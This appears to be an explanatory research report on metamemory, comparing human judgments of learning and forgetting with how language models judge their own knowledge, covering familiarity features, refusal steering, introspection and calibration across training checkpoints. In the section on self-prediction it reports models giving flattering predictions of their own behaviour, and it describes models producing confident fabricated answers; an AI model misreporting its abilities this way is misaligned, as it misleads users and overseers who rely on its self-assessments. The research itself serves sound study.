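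In *Mending Metacognitive Illusions* (2006), Koriat and Bjork compared two ways to reduce foresight bias. One made learners more sensitive to how easily they could retrieve an answer, and the other encouraged them to reason from a general theory about memory. Both improved learners' judgments and how they divided their study time.

### Predicting forgetting

Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, had reason to doubt that people would predict lower recall for a test next week than for a test today, even though everyone knows that people forget. If people judge by how easily they can process a word pair during study, their predictions shouldn't depend on the date of the test, because the date doesn't affect how easy the pair is to process.

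Researchers gave 60 students a list of 60 word pairs and assigned each student to a test immediately, the next day or a week later. Every student knew when the test would be, and in the two delayed groups the question after each pair included "tomorrow" or "in a week".

| Time of test | Average prediction | Actual recall | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 52% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Next day | 50% | 29% | 0.74 |
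| One week later | 54% | 18% | 0.70 |

Predictions were almost perfectly calibrated for the immediate test and 36 points too high for the test a week later. Students overestimated their recall most for the pairs they felt most confident about. Their predictions for pairs they rated above 50% averaged about 81% in all three groups, but recall of these pairs fell from 76% to 50% to 32%.

Discrimination, in contrast, did not decline. Forgetting lowered recall across the list, but related pairs remained much easier than unrelated ones, and the students had based their judgments largely on how related the words were. A loss that affects all items similarly makes people overconfident without making them worse at judging which items they know best.

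Earlier experiments had similar results. Koriat and colleagues cite one by Maki and Swett (1987), in which people predicted that they would remember a story about as well after a week as immediately. They also cite the study by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, whose participants predicted nearly equal recall after two weeks and after six.

To test whether people underestimate how fast they forget, Koriat and colleagues described the experiment to 22 other students and asked how many pairs people had recalled after ten minutes, a day and a week. The students' estimates fell steeply over these intervals and came close to the real results. At first this seemed to support a distinction between judgments based on the experience of studying, which don't reflect the interval, and judgments based on beliefs about memory, which do.

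Further experiments complicated this explanation by showing that people often don't apply their beliefs about forgetting, even when they have little else to base an estimate on. When each person estimated other people's recall for only one interval, their estimates averaged 47% for an immediate test, 55% for a test a day later and 44% for a test a week later, with no reliable difference between them. These people had not been studying the list for a test, so they had little experience of learning it to mislead them. In another group, students who read about a test a year later expected 37% recall, and those who read about an immediate test expected 35%.

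### Predicting learning

Kornell and Bjork (2009), in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, asked whether people make the same mistake about learning. In the first of their 12 experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, 40 students learned 24 word pairs in one to four cycles, each with a study phase and a test with feedback. While seeing the pairs for the first time, the students predicted their results on the last test they would take. The researchers made sure the students understood which test this was.

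Recall rose by 36 points from the first test to the fourth. Students who expected four cycles gave predictions only 8 points higher than students who expected one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, students studied the list one to four times before a single test. Recall rose by 24 points, while predictions were 7 points lower for four rounds of study than for one. This difference could also be due to chance.

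Kornell and Bjork used the term "stability bias" for people's tendency to expect their memory to stay as it is, and applied the term to forgetting as well. They then tried to overcome the bias by making the effect of study harder to ignore.

| How participants made predictions | Actual gain, Test 1 to Test 4 | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| For one test only | 36 points | 8 points |
| For different tests, varying from pair to pair | 47 points | 5 points |
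| The same, after a warning that people underestimate their improvement | 48 points | 15 points |
| For both Test 1 and Test 4 on every pair | 51 points | 20 points |
| For a new list, after completing all four cycles | 53 points | 20 points |

The last two rows are the most informative because participants had to predict both tests for the same pair, which made it clear that the question was about improvement. They predicted some improvement, but less than half of what they achieved. Participants in the last row underestimated their improvement even though they had just seen their own recall rise by 53 points.

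These people overestimated their results on the first test but underestimated how much they would learn after it. In the final experiment, a group that would take only one test predicted 35% recall and recalled 5%. Another group, that would go through four cycles, predicted 30% for the fourth test and recalled 71%. The two groups made nearly the same predictions because both had judged the pairs as they seemed at the time.

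Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias*, connected people's neglect of later study with their mistaken expectation that they will remember words in large type better. Type size makes no difference to memory. Williams College's *Research Overview* explains both errors by people's reliance on how easy something is to process now. They respond to type size because it affects that ease, and neglect later study because it doesn't.

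The bias has limits. After four cycles, 26 students estimated how many pairs they had recalled on either the first or the last test, and they were highly accurate. They could draw on memories of the test, which isn't possible when predicting a future one. Kornell and Bjork also cite a 1985 study by Coyne in which people correctly predicted that they would recall more words if they had longer to study them. Those participants made all their predictions in a row, before seeing any words, based only on the study times. The size of the bias may also depend on the material. Kornell and Bjork acknowledge that predictions might be more accurate for textbook passages, which take longer to learn than word pairs.

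### Underconfidence with practice

In the experiments on future learning, people predicted several tests ahead. When people instead make a new prediction before every test, with the previous result to guide them, their predictions improve in one respect but also become too low. Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan (2002) examined this pattern, known as underconfidence with practice. Predictions were slightly above recall on the first cycle and below it on later cycles.

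In 1997, Koriat tracked 24 students' predictions and recall of 70 word pairs over four cycles. Recall rose by about 40 points from the first cycle to the last and predictions by about 28, so calibration got worse, meaning that practice made students less accurate at estimating how many pairs they would recall. Practice also made them better at telling which pairs they would recall, with the gamma correlation between predictions and recall rising from 0.66 to 0.89.

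The students at first based their predictions mainly on a general sense of which pairs were hard, but with practice they came to rely on their own record. The correlation between their predictions and the relatedness of the words fell from 0.93 to 0.73. To test whether they were using personal information, Koriat replaced each student's predictions with those of another student. On the first cycle, the other student's predictions matched the student's recall almost as well as the student's own did, with a gamma of 0.63. On the fourth, the gamma was only 0.58, against 0.89 for the student's own predictions.

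Much of that record seems to come from the last test. From the second cycle on, predictions correlated more strongly with recall on the previous test (0.94) than with recall on the test they were predicting (0.84). In 2007, Bridgid Finn and Janet Metcalfe used this reliance on past tests to explain underconfidence with practice. As Kornell and Bjork describe Finn and Metcalfe's account, people expect to do as well as they did last time and overlook what they learned from taking that test and from studying again.

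The account makes a simple quantitative prediction. Let R₁ and R₂ be the shares of pairs recalled on the first and second tests, and J₂ the average prediction for the second. If people just repeat their last result, then J₂ = R₁, and their error is

J₂ − R₂ = −(R₂ − R₁)

If students simply predicted their previous score, they would be underconfident by exactly the amount they had learned since that test. In Koriat's experiment with two cycles, recall rose by 30 points, but students were underconfident by only about 18 on the second test, so their predictions were 11 or 12 points above their previous score. Students therefore can't be relying only on their memory of the past test, though people allow for too little of what they have learned since.

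Kornell and Bjork's final experiment supports Finn and Metcalfe's account more directly. Before every test, the group with four cycles predicted its result on the fourth. After a poor first test, these students lowered their predictions slightly, from 41 to 43 points below their eventual result, although they had three more rounds of study ahead. The change was in line with the evidence they had, but that evidence came from a test taken before further study improved their memory.

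A past test is therefore a good guide to which items a person will know better than others, but a poor guide to how many they will know in total. Someone who recalled one pair and missed another will probably still know the first pair better next time, even though they will know more pairs overall.

### What helps judgments catch up

Trying to retrieve an item, whether in a delayed judgment or on a test, is the most reliable way to improve discrimination. Its main limitation is that it informs people only about the items they have tried to retrieve. Navarro Báez (2024), in *Cue Learning in Metamemory*, notes that practice with tests doesn't make predictions about new material more accurate, since there is no past result to rely on. Koriat did find a small improvement in gamma, from 0.59 to 0.65, among students who received a different list the second time, which he attributed to general experience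 with the task.

Feedback has more mixed effects. In Koriat's experiment with four cycles, half of the students heard a tone whenever they gave a wrong answer or ran out of time. Both groups recalled about 67% of the pairs overall. Students who heard the tone predicted 65% on average, and the others 54%. The tone brought predictions closer to average recall, but predictions still rose more slowly than recall in both groups, and the tone had no effect on discrimination.

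Navarro Báez tested whether more detailed feedback would teach people to allow for future study. Showing participants what they had predicted for each item and whether they had recalled it didn't help. Telling them how people judge their memory and how others had actually performed did help, and it also improved discrimination. This result may not hold up, because a related article is titled *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs when neither cognitive nor metacognitive feedback is effective*, where metacognitive feedback means written information about such illusions.

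Koriat and colleagues found that drawing people's attention to the time before a test isn't enough to make their predictions account for forgetting. They asked some participants to imagine themselves taking the test either ten minutes or a week after studying. The average prediction was 43% for ten minutes and 50% for a week. They offered others about $3.50 for an accurate estimate, and the averages were 38% for ten minutes and 35% for a week. Neither difference was reliable.

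People predicted more forgetting over time when they were made to think of memory as something that declines. When each person predicted their own recall of different pairs at different intervals, the average prediction fell from 67% at ten minutes to 57% at a day and 49% at a week. This 18-point drop was about half the actual drop. Telling people about the other intervals, or changing a single word in the question, also affected predictions. The table gives average estimates from groups of students who each judged other people's memory at one interval. The last row shows estimates of forgetting converted into recall.

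| What the researchers asked | Immediately or after ten minutes | After a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pairs did people recall? | 35% | 40% | 37% |
| The same, after mentioning all three intervals | 38% | 39% | 22% |
| How many pairs did people forget? | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Even in the last row, students expected people to remember 33% of the pairs after a week, although actual recall in the first experiment was 18%. The same change of wording did not improve predictions of learning. When Kornell and Bjork asked participants how likely they were to forget each pair, the recall implied by their answers rose by 2 points over four tests, while their actual recall rose by 49.

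## What does a language model's judgment of its own knowledge rest on?

A language model, like a person, might detect that it can produce an answer, or infer this from signs such as a familiar name. To find out which, researchers can change a cue or a piece of the model's knowledge, as psychologists do with people, and see whether its judgment of what it knows changes. They can also record and alter the model's internal activity while it runs.

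### Features that respond to known names

Current language models process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use and add to. These numbers rarely mean anything individually, so researchers train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, are active only for one recognisable kind of text.

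Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then scored each feature by how often it was active on the last token of a name:

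score = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A score of 1 would mean that every known name activates the feature and no unknown name does. For features that respond to unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. To find general features, the team compared each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature with the highest minimum. This ruled out features that worked only for films, for example.

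In the version with 2 billion parameters, "Michael Jordan" activates the known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-name feature. The same happens with the film *12 Angry Men* and the invented "20 Angry Men". The best features are in the middle layers, and scores level off from about layer 9 of 26.

These features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations as the model read a question, a technique called steering. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline almost all of 100 questions, and also one about a famous player. Refusals fell sharply when the team altered the weights so that the model could no longer use the unknown-name direction. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and all these effects were weaker in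 larger models.

The team had found the features in the base model, before Google trained it to decline questions, so chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. In the base model, the signal helps regulate recall. Some components in later layers, called attention heads, copy facts from a name's last token to the place where the model writes its answer. They draw less on unknown names than on known ones, and turning up the unknown-name feature makes them draw less on a known name too.

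The features affect the model's answers about its own knowledge much less. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly.

The selection of names also makes it hard to tell familiarity apart from factual knowledge. The model was familiar with the known names and knew many facts about them, while neither was true of the unknown names. Familiar names about which the model knows little could separate the two, but the team would have discarded many of them.

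### Declining by default

Researchers at Anthropic traced how such features lead to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024. They mapped which features influence which others as the model produces a particular word, then tested the map by turning features up or down.

The researchers asked the model, among other questions, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model doesn't recognise that name. When they gave it the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport to complete, it wrote "pickleball", because the name of a sport is the most likely continuation. When a user asked the question in a conversation, it apologised and said it had no record of him.

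According to the map, the format of a conversation is enough to activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model is inclined by default to decline any question. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default, strengthen this tendency, while features for known names and known answers suppress it. The model replies "basketball" when asked about "Michael Jordan" because that name activates the suppressing features, but it remains inclined to decline when asked about "Michael Batkin", which doesn't activate them.

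Turning up the known-answer features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down during the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words that expressed uncertainty. But turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes far larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

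This circuit can let the model answer just because it recognises a name, before anything has established that it knows the fact. Hart's memory monitor, by contrast, checks for the particular answer.

### Familiar names without their facts

A model can make a confident error when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact in question. When the Anthropic researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

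Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-name features, and when the researchers turned these down far enough, the model declined to answer. Without this intervention, the features suppressed the refusal, and the model had to produce an answer. It associated Karpathy with deep learning, so a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible guess. The Israeli participants who placed Yale University in the wrong state made a similar mistake.

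A larger experiment shows how wide the gap between familiarity and knowledge can be. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used the names of 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from the obscure to the famous, and 240 invented names. Probes read the models' activity at the end of each question, before any answer. In the largest model from each of four families, the probes separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Some of this separation may reflect spelling, because a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79.

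The activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B carried information about which names were real, with an AUROC of 0.86, although the model knew hardly anything about the people and places with those names. It gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real names and never declined a question.

Familiarity is still a useful cue when a model knows more about the names it finds familiar. Bielik-11B, a model developed for Polish, answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-read tenth of names on Polish Wikipedia and 68% of the time for the most-read tenth. The familiarity signal also rose from the least-read names to the most-read. In both Bielik and Qwen3-14B, the signal helped predict errors even after Brzezinka controlled for each name's popularity and type.

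Brzezinka also confirmed the link to refusals in a newer model, Google's Gemma-4-12B. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusals from 24% to 100% for 42 well-known athletes. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals from 73% to zero for obscure and invented athletes, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random changes of the same size produced garbled text and no refusals. However, Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used to test it, and applied it throughout the answer as well as the question. This shows that the signal can control refusals, but not that it normally does.

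Gemma was the only one of the four large models that ever declined to answer. The other three never did in 1,600 answers each, although probes could detect familiarity in all of them. Gemma declined more than half of its questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognise names, found a similar split between models that often decline and "fluent hallucinators" that always produce a biography. How often a model says that it doesn't know is therefore a poor measure of its self-knowledge, because it depends heavily on whether developers trained the model to act on this familiarity signal.

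The signal can also be present when the stored fact is false. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* extends Ferrando and colleagues' work beyond English. In Arabic, the Gemma model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering works on this false belief too.

### Changing the cues

Fu and colleagues tested whether other cues affect a model's judgment when its knowledge stays the same. They used Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter they had trained to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be right.

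In the first experiment, researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. The judge's score rose with the consistency of the wrong answers, although a judge that detected missing knowledge should have scored all of these questions low. The score averaged 0.413 for the 840 questions whose most common wrong answer made up no more than about a fifth of the sample, and 0.808 for the 31 questions where the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

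This resembles Koriat's results with deceptive questions. Models tend to repeat answers they have learned well, so consistent answers are normally more likely to be right, and a judge trained on right and wrong answers could learn to rely on consistency. The overall relation was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.24. The highest group is also small, and grading errors would be concentrated there. If the answer key omitted an acceptable answer and the model gave it 16 times, the grader would count it as consistently wrong.

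Their second experiment put short texts in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | 39.7% |

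Related words and correct sentences raised both the score and accuracy, so the higher scores were justified. Unrelated words cut the score by more than two thirds, even though accuracy rose slightly. Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest score and the lowest accuracy. The judge seems to respond to how much relevant material it is given, whether or not the material is true, much as Koriat's participants responded to the letters they remembered. The unrelated words may have lowered the score simply because they were unusual, since the adapter had learned from questions in a fixed format.

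Judgments can also improve when the judge has more material. On 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.60 when the judge had only the question, 0.74 when it also had three quarters of the model's working, and 0.91 when it had all of the working. In the last case, the judge was assessing a finished solution, which is easier than predicting one.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that in these experiments they tested a model already trained to judge its knowledge, with no matching untrained model for comparison. The training may have created the sensitivity to these cues, or the original model may already have had it.

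Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argue that memorising problems leads models to overestimate their abilities. They had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were sure they could solve, and confirm this in a separate step. Software then made three altered versions of each problem by swapping technical terms for others from the same field, translating the instructions into another European language and changing the numbers by about 15%. The models could attempt each new version or mark it as beyond their ability.

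GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined 79% of the altered problems, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. If these models had judged by their grasp of the method, changing the terms and numbers should have made little difference. The reversals are good evidence that the models' judgments are unstable. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the original confidence came from having memorised similar problems, but the evidence for this is weaker, because they infer it from the reversals and didn't check what the models had memorised. Changing terms and numbers automatically can also turn a sound problem into one that makes no sense, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the problems by hand.

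### Confidence in an answer already given

A model that has just answered a question has more information for judging what it knows. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a model arrives at the confidence it states after answering, mainly using Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The model might assess its answer only when asked for a confidence rating, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it might assess the answer automatically as it finishes, store the result, and retrieve it on request.

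Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence draws on activity from before it is asked for a rating. They used the activity at the line break right after the answer, which can't depend on the later request because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When they copied this activity from a question the model had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence, its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised its confidence, while swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

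They also cut connections inside the network to the position where the model writes its rating. Cutting the connections from the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. Cutting those from the line break changed it in about 21% of cases, but only with a short prompt that offered few other routes for the information. Even then, most ratings did not change, so the stored signal is probably one of several influences on stated confidence.

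The stored signal contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity in and around the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Such an evaluation is closer to accessibility than to familiarity because it requires an answer. Despite the extra information, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. A wrong answer of the right kind, such as another novelist from the same period, may also seem to fit the question well.

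### Where the judgment forms

Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the layers at which a model forms the judgment it makes before answering. They scrambled the model's representation of the name in a question, which disrupted its yes/no judgment. Then they restored the original activity one layer at a time and measured how much the judgment recovered.

Recovery was strongest about two thirds of the way through the layers in Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In the 7-billion version, it peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for all six wordings of the judgment prompt tested, on 40 questions. The study cites earlier research by Meng and colleagues that placed factual recall in the middle layers of GPT models, at about one third of the depth. The study didn't trace recall in the Qwen models, so the comparison is between different models as well as different tasks.

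Changes in the weights provided similar evidence. Training Qwen2.5-7B on facts changed the early and middle layers most, while training it on judgments mainly changed the late ones. If recall and judgment depend on partly separate layers, an update could change one without changing the other much.

Part of the late peak may also show where the model selects the word "yes" or "no" rather than where it assesses its knowledge. The peak occurs at the tokens just before the reply, whereas restoring the question itself helps mainly in the early and middle layers. Kumaran and colleagues note about their own experiments that restoring late activity at the position that produces the output will recover almost any output. Fu and colleagues caution that the peak's location depends on the prompt, the tokens they chose and the type of intervention.

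### Evidence for and against introspection

Models may still have some access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set several conditions for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before describing it.

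To test this, Lindsey recorded the activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one case, the concept was text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported something unusual related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings, and the other Claude models succeeded less often. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. The experiment also did not directly demonstrate the last condition, that the model registers its state internally.

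These results are evidence against the view that models only repeat what people write about AI. But a feeling of knowing based on direct access would require a model to know whether a fact is available in its weights before trying to retrieve it. Lindsey didn't test this ability, which is different from noticing a concept that is currently active.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found little sign that models have special knowledge of how they behave. They ran models from six companies through nine tests, which measured, for example, how often a model gives in to pushback, breaks a rule or answers exam questions correctly. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour when models were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact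 test questions.

Models' answers predicted their own behaviour just as well when the same questions were about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. Models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and to apply it to themselves, with a bias towards flattering answers.

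The study's exam test, which asked about accuracy in different subjects, came closest to testing self-knowledge as this report uses the term. When models could see the questions, the correlation was 0.43 for predictions of their own accuracy and 0.40 for predictions of the accuracy of AI in general. But this test also gave models the least to know about themselves in particular, because they largely agreed on which subjects were hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to each model. Accuracy across a whole subject is also a poor guide to single questions, where Kadavath and colleagues did find that a model's confidence partly reflected its own knowledge. The study therefore shows that general beliefs about AI can look like self-knowledge, but it doesn't rule out self-knowledge about individual facts.

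### What each cue does when knowledge changes

The evidence on familiar names is the strongest, since it includes interventions on several models. It also has the clearest consequence for updates. Suppose a model's judgment depends only on how familiar a question is:

J(q) = g(familiarity of q)

An update that changes the answer but not the familiarity of the question leaves J(q) unchanged. If a model forgets who won a famous match, the teams' names are still just as familiar, so it remains confident that it knows the answer, which is now an illusion. If it learns the name of an obscure town's mayor from a few examples, the town may still seem unfamiliar, and the model then makes an error of omission by doubting that it knows the name.

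Familiarity can change with enough training. Brzezinka compared two models before and after their developers trained them further on Polish text. The correlation between the familiarity signal and the popularity of Polish names rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Such training would have exposed the models to many of the names repeatedly, which a small update on a few facts would not do. Because Brzezinka fitted a new probe to each model, the results show that information about familiarity changed inside the network, but they don't show whether a judge trained on the old model would have read it correctly.

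A judgment based on the answer itself is more likely to keep up with learning and forgetting, because an update that changes the answer also changes what is being judged. It could still be wrong if training makes an answer more consistent without making it correct, as training on a false or outdated answer would tend to do.

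## Does a model's confidence change when its knowledge changes during training?

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it is trained on trillions of tokens of text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during this stage, and some publish them. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can put the same questions to an early one and a late one and see whether confidence has changed along with the answers.

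At first sight, a model's confidence keeps pace with what it learns. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) followed the open Pythia models through pretraining. Their calibration error in predicting text settled at a low level early on, while their accuracy kept rising. Probes also seem to keep working as training continues. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained at step 200 scored 0.657 on one benchmark at that step and 0.654 at step 1,200. A probe newly trained at step 1,200 scored 0.665.

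### What checkpoints have in common

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a model's knowledge changes little between successive checkpoints. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered 59.5% of nearly 5,000 trivia questions correctly when it was 40% of the way through pretraining, and 65.6% at the end. It went from wrong to right on 527 questions and from right to wrong on 226. Its correctness didn't change on the other 85%, so a fixed confidence score would have predicted correctness on those questions equally well at both points.

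Wang and colleagues, who published these figures, took an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and reused it for the same questions at later checkpoints, without consulting those checkpoints. Across three models and two sets of questions, the reused scores separated the later checkpoints' right and wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.815 and 0.846, compared with 0.873 to 0.903 for freshly computed scores. Most of a late checkpoint's apparent self-knowledge could therefore come from a score that reflects nothing the model has learned or forgotten since the early checkpoint.

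A model can forget even common facts during pretraining, while learning some rare ones. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining in intervals of 20,000 steps. The model forgot about 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times within an interval, and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

### How a contrast set works

Wang and colleagues use the term persistent calibration for confidence that matches what a model knows at every point in training, without retraining the judgment after each update. They test for it by comparing pairs of checkpoints on their contrast set, where only one checkpoint in each pair is right. Judging by difficulty alone gives an AUROC of 0.5 on this set, as did the reused scores.

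They tested Olmo 3 in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Marin 8B, a model from another open project. For Olmo, the early checkpoints came from 10%, 20% and 30% of pretraining and the late ones from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they divided the six published checkpoints into three early and three late. The questions came from TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with about 5,000 of each for training and another 5,000 for testing. They also used 2,719 biomedical questions from the BioASQ collection, but only for testing. A language model marked the answers. One of the researchers checked 100 of its marks by hand and disagreed only where the answer key had left out an acceptable answer.

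One of their confidence measures, which requires no training, was answer consistency weighted by how probable each answer was. For another, they trained a low-rank adapter on the early checkpoints to rate a proposed answer from 0 to 9, then attached it to the late checkpoints. They compared both measures with an "oracle", the same kind of adapter trained on the late checkpoints. A developer could not train an oracle for a model that doesn't exist yet, but the oracle's results give an idea of how much an adapter could learn.

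Confidence scores need an adjustment before anyone can check their calibration on a contrast set. Suppose two checkpoints are each 80% confident in their answers to every question, and each is right 80% of the time. On the contrast set exactly one of them is right each time, so half of the answers are wrong and 80% looks far too high, although both checkpoints were perfectly calibrated. Wang and colleagues correct for this by asking how likely each answer is to be the right one, given that only one is. With confidences p₁ and p₂, the adjusted values are

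p₁′ = p₁(1 − p₂) / Z and p₂′ = p₂(1 − p₁) / Z, where Z = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that only the first answer is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives about 0.73 and 0.27. Two confidences of 0.8 become 0.5 each.

The formula treats the two checkpoints' errors as independent. They generally aren't, because a later checkpoint keeps most of an earlier one's answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this dependence matters little on questions where the answers differ, and they got the same pattern of results with an adjustment fitted to the data.

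There is another way to do well on a contrast set without any self-knowledge. Later checkpoints know more, so a judge can simply trust whichever checkpoint is later. For Marin 8B on TriviaQA, this rule alone gives an AUROC of 0.783. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a class-balanced measure. Each question counts as 1 if the right answer had the higher confidence, −1 if the wrong answer did, and 0 for a tie. They average these values separately for facts gained and facts lost, then take the midpoint:

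balanced score = ½ (average over facts gained + average over facts lost)

Always trusting the later checkpoint scores 1 on every fact gained and −1 on every fact lost, so its balanced score is 0. The score is 1 if the right answer always has the higher confidence. A score of 0.3 means the right answer had the higher confidence about 65% of the time, counting facts gained and lost equally.

### Results on the facts that changed

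The table gives AUROCs. "Early adapter" is the adapter trained only on early checkpoints.

| Model and questions | Consistency, all questions | Oracle, all questions | Consistency, contrast set | Early adapter, contrast set | Oracle, contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
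| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 | 0.898 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

Consistency is almost as good as the oracle on all questions, and in one case slightly better, but it is always behind on the contrast sets, which contain only the questions where knowledge changed. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy, the gap grows from 0.004 on all questions to 0.065 on the contrast set. Always trusting the later checkpoint would have scored 0.735 there, not much less than the 0.760 for consistency. Better calibration doesn't close the gap. When Wang and colleagues recalibrated the consistency scores of Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, the calibration error on all questions fell from 7% to under 2%, but the AUROC on the contrast set barely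 changed (0.734 against 0.733).

The early adapter's results varied more. It came within 0.034 of the oracle for Olmo 3 7B on Jeopardy, but for Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA it did worse than the rule of trusting the later checkpoint, which scored 0.712.

Confidence follows learning better than it follows forgetting. In all six rows, consistency did better on facts gained than on facts lost, and the difference was largest for Marin 8B on TriviaQA. The published averages and the sizes of the contrast sets imply that the right answer had the higher consistency for a little over 80% of the facts Marin gained, but for only about 44% of those it lost, which is worse than guessing. The oracle reached about 54% on the lost facts. This is probably because a model's answers become more consistent during training, whether or not they are right. When a wrong answer replaces a right one, the model may therefore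 be more confident in it than it ever was in the right one. On Jeopardy, the same calculation gives roughly 71% for facts gained and 62% for facts lost, so the imbalance depends a good deal on the questions.

Even the oracle's skill was partly specific to trivia. Wang and colleagues trained adapters for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA and tested them on the biomedical questions. On the contrast sets, the oracle's AUROC was 0.691 and the early adapter's was 0.680, so training on the late checkpoints no longer helped much. Both adapters still did better than consistency, which scored 0.602.

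### Judging one model with another

If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalized Correctness Models* that models generally don't have this advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two large open models, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly, without showing them Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted both models' correctness more accurately than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers.

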